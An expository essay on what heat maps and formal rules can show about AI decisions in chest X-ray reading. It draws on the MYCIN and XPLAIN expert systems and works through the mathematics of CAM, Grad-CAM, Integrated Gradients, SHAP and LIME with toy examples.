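# What heat maps and formal rules can show about a learned model's decision, with radiology AI as the main case

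## The questions people ask about a decision and the tools offered to answer them

Heat maps and formal rules are two kinds of tool for explaining a machine-learning model's output. A heat map is a coloured overlay on an image that shows how much each region influenced the output. A formal rule is a logical statement, such as "if these features are present, the output is pneumonia", from which a reader can prove conclusions. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, a field that exists because the most accurate image models contain no rules a person could read. Radiology is a good test case because hospitals already run such models on chest X-rays, doctors act on the results, and later evidence can often settle whether a result was right.

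When a model flags pneumonia on the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough, the doctor may ask why. That question has at least four meanings, and the available tools address some of them much better than others. Telling the meanings apart requires some idea of how the model got from the X-ray to the flag.

### From pixels to a flag

The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, the weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, described an early network for this task, with 121 layers of such steps. The design is still in use. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used the same 121-layer type for one of the two models they tested.

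To train their network, Rajpurkar and colleagues used 112,120 frontal chest radiographs from 30,805 patients, a public collection whose makers had used software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. An image counted as positive if its labels included pneumonia and as negative otherwise. The team shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values, which the network turned into a probability of pneumonia. A formula called the loss measured how far that probability was from the label, and the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The procedure repeated this with 16 images at a time, and the team kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on a separate group of patients.

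No one describes pneumonia to the network. Training gives weight to anything in the pixels that helps match the labels, whether it is a cloudy patch of lung or something that merely tends to accompany the label.

The weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed afterward. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet to test it across three hospital systems, and their version had 6,963,081 of these numbers. When a new radiograph comes in, the early layers compute how well each small patch matches simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine those results into larger patterns. The last layer adds these results into a single number, the class score. A fixed function converts this score to a value between 0 and 1 so that it can serve as a probability, and the program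 flags the radiograph if the probability exceeds a threshold.

People choose the threshold for flagging an image. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore clinic that lowered the threshold of a commercial tool from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormal radiographs. An image with a score of 0.12 would have passed as normal under the old setting but counts as abnormal under the new one, even though the image and the model's weights are unchanged. Part of the answer to "why did it flag this?" is therefore a policy decision, which no heat map will show.

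This product gives the doctor fairly little information. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* lists its ten findings, each with a score from 0 to 100 and a map marking its location. Pneumonia is not one of them. The closest is consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or cells instead of air, and the doctor still has to judge whether pneumonia is the cause.

A network of this kind is a non-formal model, meaning that learned numerical weights, not written rules, determine its behaviour. It is still an exact mathematical function, and even rounding can affect its output. Chapagai and colleagues found that small differences in arithmetic between two computing environments changed 0.18% of one model's decisions. An engineer can record every multiplication and addition that led from a given radiograph to its score, but no line of that record refers to an infection.

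### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Three measures of accuracy are common in this literature, and a small example can explain them. Suppose a network scores nine patients for pneumonia. The four patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the five without it get 0.6, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

With the threshold at 0.5, the program flags the patients at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who get a flag, here two of four, or 50%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who get no flag, here four of five, or 80%. With the threshold lowered to 0.18, the program flags all four sick patients but gives a second false alarm, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 60%. The Singapore clinic also accepted lower specificity for higher sensitivity, and at its lower threshold the tool had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity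 of 71.7%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. The area under it, the AUROC (AUC in some papers), equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The nine patients form 20 such pairs, and the sick patient scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. CheXNet reached 0.768 for pneumonia.

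Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can stay high despite a serious failure. If all nine scores were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.85, but the program would flag nobody at a threshold of 0.5. Chapagai and colleagues found a similar failure when they ran a network trained on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on radiographs from Stanford. For edema (fluid in the lungs), sensitivity at the old threshold fell from 0.424 to 0.008, while the AUROC stayed above 0.82.

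Doctors also have good reason to ask about a model's flags because many can be false, especially when the disease is rare. Zech and colleagues set their NIH-trained network to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. Specificity on NIH images was then about 25%, and since only about one image in eighty carried a pneumonia label, just 1.5% of the flags were right. That setting is extreme, but even with thresholds that balanced missed findings against false alarms, between 47% and 66% of the flags in Chapagai and colleagues' study were false, depending on the model and the hospital.

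### Four meanings of "why"

The doctor's question could be any of these:

- Which features of the image influenced the output?
- By what steps did the network compute it?
- Is it correct, that is, does this patient have pneumonia?
- Is it justified, that is, are there good grounds for believing it?

People in the field slide between them. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about chest X-ray tools. One AI expert said that radiologists do not expect to understand the whole model but "need to know why it flags something". Another said that a heat map shows "what the AI is looking at". The second remark sounds like a reply to the first, but it is an answer about influence, and a radiologist who wants to know why there is a flag may well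 be asking for grounds. (It is also loose as a description. Every pixel enters the calculation; the map marks the ones that counted for more.)

Other clinicians mostly want to know whether an algorithm is correct. In the interviews on electrocardiogram software in *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024), most participants did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, provided that its accuracy was high. A doctor at the Singapore clinic asked for the sensitivity, the specificity and the "gold standard" used to measure them. The gold standard matters because labels extracted from old reports contain errors. Chapagai and colleagues think that some of the "false" flags in the NIH data were probably real findings that the labels had missed.

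The record of the model's arithmetic fully answers the question about steps, but it is of no use to the doctor. The title of a 2021 article, *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, is a fair reply to anyone who finds this unacceptable, because radiologists cannot report how their own visual system arrived at a reading either, and they often disagree with one another.

Radiologists, though, can give reasons that a colleague can check. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, recorded 13 radiologists and residents as they explained chest X-rays to other practitioners. The speakers pointed to a region, which is all that a heat map does. They also named what was there in professional terms ("ground glass opacity"), inferred a likely cause, and tied it to the patient's circumstances and the next test to order, hedging and mentioning alternatives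 along the way.

The reasons a radiologist gives for a decision may not be the ones that led to it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) distinguishes explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons for it. The paper notes that people often justify a decision without knowing the actual reasons. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) likewise treats a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. The distinction also applies to networks, since an accurate explanation of a score may show that it was based on bad reasons.

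### Right by luck, wrong on good grounds

The last two questions on the list are separate because a flag can be correct without being justified. Staff use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and in one hospital that Zech and colleagues studied, portable images from the emergency department carried a distinctive text marker. They warned that a network could learn to give portable images a higher probability of pneumonia. Suppose the network in the example did, and that the marker alone pushed two patients over the threshold, one with pneumonia and one without. Both flags rest on the marker and not on anything in the patients' lungs, so the correct flag is no better justified than the false one.

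Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, compares such cases to a stopped clock. Someone who glances at the clock when it happens to be right forms a true belief about the time, but the belief has no connection to the actual time.

Accuracy over many patients does not remove the problem. Pneumonia was more common in the images from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). Zech and colleagues ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, without using the radiographs, and got an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled data, which would be a respectable result for a network. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, says that performance metrics "assess outcomes, not reasoning".

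In the reverse case, which is more ordinary, the evidence in the image supports the network's flag but the flag is wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that pneumonia on a radiograph is often vague and can resemble other diseases or harmless abnormalities. Zech and colleagues add that a positive radiograph is necessary but not sufficient for the diagnosis, which also depends on the patient's symptoms and history. A network might respond to an opacity that a careful radiologist would also read as pneumonia, and the patient might turn out to have something else.

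Accounts differ on what it takes for an output to count as justified. According to reliabilism, a prominent theory, a belief is justified if the process behind it usually yields true beliefs. A network that relied on the marker could pass that test wherever the marker tracked the disease closely enough. Vandenburgh grants this but argues that the doctor would have a justified belief without having knowledge. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, apply justification to the use of the model as a whole and base its reliability on its track record. They acknowledge an opposing view that the reasons for the particular decision must be revealed. On all of these views, whether one flag was correct does not settle whether it was justified.

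### What the tools offer

The heat map is the most familiar tool, and CheXNet came with one in 2017. It usually shows warm colours over the regions that contributed most to the class score, and a separate procedure computes it after training, leaving the network unchanged. It addresses the question of influence, but mainly shows where in the image the influence came from. A warm patch at the base of a lung could equally reflect an opacity there or a tube that crosses the same spot. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two ways in which a map can be good. It is plausible if it highlights the areas of lung where a radiologist would expect signs of pneumonia. It has fidelity, or faithfulness, if it matches what the model actually computes. A doctor can judge plausibility by eye, but checking faithfulness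 requires experiments on the network.

Extracted rules come from a simpler model, called a surrogate, that someone fits to imitate the network. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes two versions, a decision tree that approximates the network everywhere and a simple model that approximates it only near one case. For the patient with the cough, a rule might run "opacity in the lower lung and normal heart size, therefore flag". This rule describes the surrogate, even though it reads like a reason for the network's decision. If the surrogate agrees with the network on 95 images out of 100, the doctor may be looking at one of the five where they disagree. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an "opacity" before a rule can mention it, because the network receives pixels.

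Proved explanations are derived from the network's own arithmetic, not from a surrogate that imitates it. A proof might show that as long as a certain set of pixels keeps its present values, the network will still flag the image, whatever values the other pixels take within a stated range. Neither a heat map nor a surrogate provides such a guarantee. But the guarantee is only about influence, so the proof would be just as valid if those pixels spelled out the label of a portable scanner.

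## Rule-based medical programs: a recorded process without a justification

Even before image-reading networks, people could know a program's whole process without knowing whether its advice was justified. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built medical expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice by applying knowledge people had written down for them. Anyone could print the program's rules and the record of a case to see what had influenced an output. These programs are therefore a good test of whether seeing the whole process is enough to show that advice is justified.

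### How MYCIN chained its rules

In 1972, a group at Stanford began work on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on serious infections. It used laboratory results and the patient's history to work out which organisms were likely and which antibiotics to give. To do this, it applied if-then rules that the team had acquired from medical experts. Rule 9, one of the shorter ones, concludes that an organism is *Neisseria*, a group that includes a cause of meningitis, if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round. The conclusion has a certainty factor of 0.8, which expresses how strongly to believe it if both conditions are definitely true.

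MYCIN worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules with conclusions about identity and tried them one by one. If a rule depended on the organism's category, finding the category became a new goal with its own rules. When a fact had to come from the doctor, the program displayed a question. It stored all of this in a "history tree", which listed each goal, the rules it had tried, and the condition that had made a rule fail.

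*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the commands for reading that record. In its sample consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program responds with Rule 37, listing the conditions already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen) and the one still open, that the infection began outside the hospital. If that condition also holds, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up one goal and shows Rule 3, which uses the organism's category to find its identity.

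HOW works in the other direction, from a fact back to its source. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the fact about oxygen, it cites Rule 27. For the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. The doctor can also ask about conclusions MYCIN did not draw. In another example, MYCIN rules out streptococcus because the only rule that could conclude it requires a round organism, and this one is a rod.

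These explanations were necessarily faithful because they came from the same rules and history that had produced the advice. They fully showed what had influenced the advice and what steps had led to it, but checking whether the advice was correct required a separate study. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979) describes a blinded comparison between the program and clinicians. An earlier study had given encouraging results, but it was unblinded, and the specialists had disagreed about the best treatment for the test cases.

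### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, discovered what MYCIN's rules lacked when he tried to teach with them. His tutoring program, GUIDON, used the rules with medical students, on the theory that learners would understand rules acquired from experts.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) quotes a rule from MYCIN: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule leaves out the medical reason for avoiding this antibiotic. Growing bones take up the drug through chelation, a chemical process, and the child's permanent teeth then discolour. This is undesirable, so the doctor should choose another drug. MYCIN contained none of this reasoning. It could show that the rule had fired because the patient was six, but not why the patient's age mattered.

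Ten years later, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, quoted the rule with an age limit of 7 instead of 8. Nothing in the rule would help a reader decide which number is right, but a reader who knows about the teeth would at least know what to look up.

A doctor who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. Clancey points out that if an infection might kill a young patient, the doctor may have to prescribe tetracycline and accept the stained teeth. His other example is an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught this disease by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients had not been there, and unusual winds had carried the organisms to them. An expert who understood how the infection starts could make sense of the cases, but MYCIN could not diagnose them with its rules.

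In ordinary cases, MYCIN performed well without any of this knowledge, and the experts did not use much of it either. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey's explanation is that the intermediate steps rarely change from one patient to the next, so an experienced doctor does not need to go through them.

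### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into structure, strategy and support, and illustrated them with Rule 543. The rule applies to patients with bacterial meningitis when the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial. If such a patient is taking corticosteroids, it suggests *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.4 and two other organisms with lower certainty.

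Support is the knowledge that justifies the link. For example, steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.

Structure is how the concepts are related. For example, the three organisms are all gram-negative rods, and steroids are one of several things that can compromise a patient's defences. A doctor takes such relations for granted, but MYCIN's knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

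Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider first. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before it checked whether the meningitis was bacterial, because the rule writers had put the conditions in that order. Their reason was not in the program. MYCIN also tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) calls "completely arbitrary". The record preserved both kinds of order exactly but did not show which one reflected medical thinking.

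The rules could also mislead a careful reader. Under Rule 535, alcoholism is evidence for certain organisms, but only if the patient is over 17. The age condition is there to avoid a pointless question, because the authors assumed that children are not alcoholics, but it looks like a medical finding about age. The certainty factors are also ambiguous. According to Clancey, they generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgment about how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. The 0.4 for *E. coli* may therefore be partly a policy, much like the threshold for flagging a radiograph.

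It is hard to say how much support an explanation should include. The reasons behind the tetracycline rule soon lead into the theory of chemical bonds, which is more detail than almost anyone wants. Clancey thought that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar. But a familiar explanation can satisfy people and lead to the right diagnosis while being false. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biological research had discredited that account, but it was still a good way to remember a useful rule.

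### Reasons that programmers use and programs do not need

William Swartout ran into the same problem at MIT with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis is a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic one, and the program reduced the dose for patients with conditions that make the drug more dangerous, such as high blood calcium. It explained itself by translating its code into English. If a doctor asked why it needed the calcium level, it answered that the top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. The code for that check set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if calcium was above 10. All of this was accurate, but it did not tell the doctor why high calcium calls for a lower dose.

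In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he tried to answer himself. One asked why the dose was temporarily reduced. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. He did not formally analyze these sessions, but the program's own explanation routines could not answer this question.

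Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, argues that this is to be expected. The programmer has to know why calcium matters to write the check, but the code runs without that knowledge, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. A better English translation of the code would not supply the reason, because the code does not contain it.

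His remedy was to have a computer write the advisor and keep a record of why it wrote each part. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes the system in detail. It works roughly like this:

1. The developers enter a domain model, which contains facts about causes and effects. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis can each increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. That can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the rhythm. The model contains no advice about what to do.
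2. They also enter domain principles, which are general methods. One of them is for anticipating a drug's toxicity: look for any finding that causes a danger which the drug also causes, and if the patient has it, give less of the drug.
3. An automatic programmer called the Writer starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches "anticipate toxicity", it searches the model for everything that fits the principle. It finds high calcium, low potassium and damaged heart muscle, and writes a check for each.
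4. The Writer then has to combine the checks, since a patient may have both high calcium and low potassium. It confirms from the model that neither causes the other and that their effects add up. It therefore puts the checks in sequence, so that a patient with both problems gets two reductions. Each one multiplies the dose by a number below 1, which ensures that the dose never becomes negative.
5. The Writer continues until every goal has become a basic operation such as multiplication. Those operations are the finished advisor. The tree of goals above them remains available, together with the principles and facts that the Writer used.

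XPLAIN uses this tree to produce its explanations. A doctor who asks why the program requests the potassium level now learns that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. The explanation adds that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter explanation that points out the similarity to potassium. Tags in the principles let XPLAIN omit the bookkeeping steps that cluttered the older explanations.

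The work also exposed a medical error, a less expected benefit. The old advisor treated myxedema, a disease caused by low thyroid function, as another condition that makes patients sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. When Swartout and his colleagues tried to fit myxedema into the domain model, they saw that its effect did not add to the others as the principle required. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. It does not make the heart more sensitive to the drug.

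The old program had described this step as accurately as the others, and nothing in its record marked it as a mistake. Less digitalis may well be right for such a patient in either case, so the advice could also have looked sensible. The error was discovered only because the developers had to write down a reason for the step.

XPLAIN's reasons still stop at the domain model. It could report that calcium increases automaticity, but the evidence for that claim was in the medical literature, not in the program. The developers also had to supply the numerical constants. In one of Swartout's examples, high calcium lowers the dose from 0.25 to 0.20 because the constant is 0.8. The causal account explains why the dose falls, but not why it falls by a fifth. XPLAIN also rebuilt only part of the old advisor. For example, the routines for judging whether the drug was working had not yet been written.

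### Clancey's second thoughts

In the 1993 notes, Clancey still thought the division into structure, strategy and support held up, but he no longer saw support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, and wrote that any number of rationales for or against a rule are possible as circumstances change. The tetracycline rule illustrates this, since the risk to a child's teeth is a good reason for the rule if another antibiotic will work, but a weak one if the child may die without tetracycline.

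He also criticized himself for once labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". A more accurate label, he wrote, would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." With hindsight, he would have challenged medical students to defeat MYCIN with new cases from the clinic and to explain why it failed.

XPLAIN's achievement was limited, because printing a causal explanation for advice does not prove the advice right, and someone else might be able to write an equally fluent explanation against it. But people can check a stated reason. Swartout's group could compare the supposed effect of myxedema with the medical literature, which they could not have done with the number 0.67 alone.

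### What carries over to a learned network

MYCIN's rules are a fully formal representation, so a reader who has the rules and the facts of a case can derive the advice and confirm that no step is missing. But the advice can follow validly from a bad rule. If someone changed the age limit in the tetracycline rule from 8 to 80, MYCIN would withhold the drug from nearly everyone. The WHY command would still display the altered rule, and the derivation would still be valid.

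Formal rules were still useful, because a doctor who suspected the altered rule could find it, see which conclusions depended on it, and ask the people responsible what they had meant. Clancey did much of this when he reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN. He needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to work out what the conditions were for.

People had reasons for choosing the images, labels and design of a network that reads chest X-rays, and others can question those choices. But training set the network's weights, and nobody had a reason for any particular one. Some of MYCIN's rules were also just correlations whose mechanism no one understood, but a person had proposed each rule as medical knowledge and could be asked to defend it.

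Swartout considered whether a system could work back from a finished program to the principles behind it, but he thought this would take about as much medical knowledge as writing the program, and that more than one interpretation might fit the code. The digitalis program at least had a programmer, whose actual reasons an interpretation could match or miss. An analyst might find that a network responds to lung opacities much as a radiologist would, which would be a good reason to take its flags more seriously. But that reason would be the analyst's own, arrived at after training, and it would need evidence from the network and from patients. Likewise, a rule extracted from a network may read exactly like one of MYCIN's, but there is no expert who could explain why its age limit is 8.

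## How heat maps are computed and what can be proved about them

Six methods of computing heat maps from a trained network are in common use: the gradient map, the class activation map, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. Their results look similar but measure different things. Researchers have also proved that some of them cannot support conclusions readers naturally draw.

Let $f(x)$ be the class score of a radiograph $x$ with pixel values $x_1$ to $x_d$. Each heat map method assigns a number to every pixel or patch of the image.

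### The gradient map

The simplest method measures how quickly the score changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter:

$$G_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right|$$

If this number is 3 for some pixel, raising its brightness by 0.001 changes the score by about 0.003. A computer can find the numbers for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, the same technique that training uses to adjust the weights, so the map takes little computation. The map tends to be speckled. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes a partial remedy, SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several copies of the image with a little random noise added to each.

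The gradient map shows which pixels would change the score most if they were altered very slightly, which is different from showing which pixels the score came from. Suppose a toy network takes only two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which measure how opaque the left and right lower lung are, from 0 (clear) to 1. Its score is $a+b$, capped at 1 because either opacity is enough for a flag. For a patient with $a=b=1$, the score is 1, and a slight change to either input leaves it at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero and the map is blank, even though the score would be 0 without the two opacities.

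### The class activation map

Class activation maps, which CheXNet used for its heat maps, are computed from the network's last layers rather than from the image's pixels. Those layers represent the radiograph as a stack of coarse grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. In the 121-layer network of Chapagai and colleagues, a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels becomes 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 positions each.

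To get from the channels to a class score, the network averages each channel over all its positions, multiplies the average by a weight for the finding, and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias. If $A_k(u,v)$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$, and the grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the score is

$$f=b+\sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)\right)$$

The class activation map uses the same channels and weights but skips the averaging:

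$$M(u,v)=\sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$$

Software enlarges this small grid and lays it over the radiograph, which is why such maps look like soft blobs.

Adding up the map over all positions gives $\sum_k w_k\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)$. The inner sum is $HW$ times the average of channel $k$, so the total is $HW$ times the weighted sum of the averages. According to the formula for the score, that weighted sum is $f-b$. Therefore

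$$\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=HW\,(f-b)$$

A grid of 2 by 2 positions is enough to see this at work. Take two channels with weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 0:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=2A_1-A_2=\begin{pmatrix}7&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both channels have an average of 1, so the score is $2\cdot1-1\cdot1=1$. The map's values add up to $7-1-1-1=4$, which is the score times the four positions.

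If the 4 in the first channel moves to another corner, the 7 in the map moves with it and the score is still 1. If the 4 is spread evenly, so that the first channel is 1 everywhere, the map is also 1 everywhere and the score is still 1. The model can therefore give the same score whether the map has one hot spot or is uniform.

Each entry in the map has a precise meaning. Setting both channels to zero in the upper-left corner would lower the score from 1 to −0.75. This drop of 1.75 equals that corner's map value, 7, divided by the number of positions, 4. The map is exact in the limited sense that it shows how the final evidence for the score was distributed over the grid.

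Chapagai and colleagues describe the heat map as a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarizes, so the map does not independently check the score. If the network is confident because of a text marker, the map's values will add up to a large total, just as they would for an opacity. The map does add information about location, and a hot spot over a corner of the film could expose the marker. In Chapagai and colleagues' hospital data, however, location gave little indication of whether a flag was correct.

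The identity also covers only the last step of the network. Each position in the 10 by 10 grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the earlier layers have mixed in information from outside that square. Moving an opacity within a real radiograph may change the channel values themselves, and therefore the score.

### Grad-CAM

The class activation map works only if the network ends in average pooling and a linear layer. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, Grad-CAM removed that restriction by calculating the channel weights from gradients:

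$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k(u,v)},\qquad L(u,v)=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kA_k(u,v)\right)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect that slightly strengthening channel $k$ has on the score. Grad-CAM then combines the channels as before and replaces every negative value with zero.

In a network with average pooling, each value in channel $k$ affects the score at the constant rate $w_k/HW$, so $\alpha_k = w_k/HW$. Grad-CAM then equals the positive part of the class activation map divided by $HW$. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs. After rescaling, the two maps differed by at most 0.00002, compared with a peak value of about 31.

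In the 2 by 2 example, Grad-CAM gives 1.75 in the upper-left corner and 0 in the three cells that had been −1. A reader can therefore see where there was evidence for the finding but not where there was evidence against it. The map's total also no longer corresponds to the score.

For other designs, Grad-CAM only approximates where the supporting evidence lay, because a channel's effect may change as the channel gets stronger. Chapagai and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and has no pooling step at the end. They could still calculate Grad-CAM for it, but the maps were much less specific about location.

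### Integrated Gradients

A blank gradient map for a patient with two opacities is unhelpful, and Integrated Gradients avoids it by measuring slopes along a whole path instead of at one point. The path starts from a reference image $x'$, the baseline, and gradually changes it into the patient's radiograph:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t\,(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

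In practice, a program computes the gradient at a few dozen intermediate images and averages the results.

If clear lungs are the baseline for the toy network, $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1. The score has a slope of 1 for each number during the first half of the path, then stays at its cap with a slope of 0, so each opacity gets an attribution of 0.5. With Integrated Gradients, the attributions always add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline score, which is 1 here.

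A path-based heat map shows how each pixel contributed to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline, along a path between the two. Someone has to choose both the baseline and the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common baselines: an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, and a blurred version of the image.

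The choice of baseline can limit what a map can show. With an all-black baseline, a black pixel in the radiograph has $x_i-x'_i=0$, so its attribution is exactly zero, however the network uses it. Air looks black on an ordinary chest X-ray. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, so the dark area itself may be the sign of disease, yet it would get little or no attribution with this baseline.

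### SHAP

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, the Shapley value. The features are the players, and the payoff is the score:

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $v(S)$ is the average score when the features in $S$ keep the patient's values and the others are "absent". The formula gives the change in score when feature $i$ is added, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time.

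In the toy example, let an absent opacity mean clear lung. Whichever opacity is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives $a$ and $b$ 0.5 each.

SHAP measures how much a feature adds to the score, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be introduced. Calculating this exactly for an image would require the model's score for every subset of its pixels, which is impossible in practice, so programs estimate it. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 other radiographs to stand in for absent pixels and took 100 samples for each explanation.

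Absence needs a definition because a network always expects a full image. The usual version, interventional SHAP, fills the gaps with values from other patients regardless of what surrounds them. The result can be half of one chest and half of another, an image no scanner would produce, and the attribution depends on how the network responds to it. The conditional version fills the gaps only with values that fit the visible pixels, which is much harder to estimate. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions of $v$ agree only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels certainly are not. (Researchers who work with logic have a further objection, that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order.)

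### LIME

LIME fits a simple surrogate to the network's behaviour around one image. It divides the image into patches and creates many versions with some patches hidden. It then looks for the weighted sum of visible patches that best matches the network's scores on those versions:

$$\min_{w_0,\dots,w_m}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\left(f(x_z)-w_0-\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_jz_j\right)^2$$

In this formula, $z_j$ is 1 if patch $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, $x_z$ is the resulting image, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. Many programs also limit how many patches can have a non-zero weight. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 versions of each radiograph and set the hidden patches to zero.

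In the toy example, the image has only four versions, which the network scores 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the best fit is $0.25+0.5a+0.5b$. For the patient with two opacities this gives 1.25, although the network's score is 1. The weights describe the simple formula that best fits the network's scores on the altered images, and a heat map made from them would not show this error.

### Different answers from correct calculations

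The methods can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Give the toy network a new score, $a\times b^2$, which is high only if both lungs are opaque and which depends more steeply on the right lung. For the same patient, with $a=b=1$, the methods give these attributions for $a$ and $b$:

| Method | Score $a+b$, capped at 1 | Score $a\times b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
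| Integrated Gradients, from clear lungs | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| SHAP, absent means clear | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, four versions weighted equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For the second score, Integrated Gradients gives the right lung twice as much credit as the left, while SHAP and LIME divide the credit equally. This is because SHAP and LIME evaluate the score only with each lung fully clear or fully opaque, where $b$ and $b^2$ are equal.

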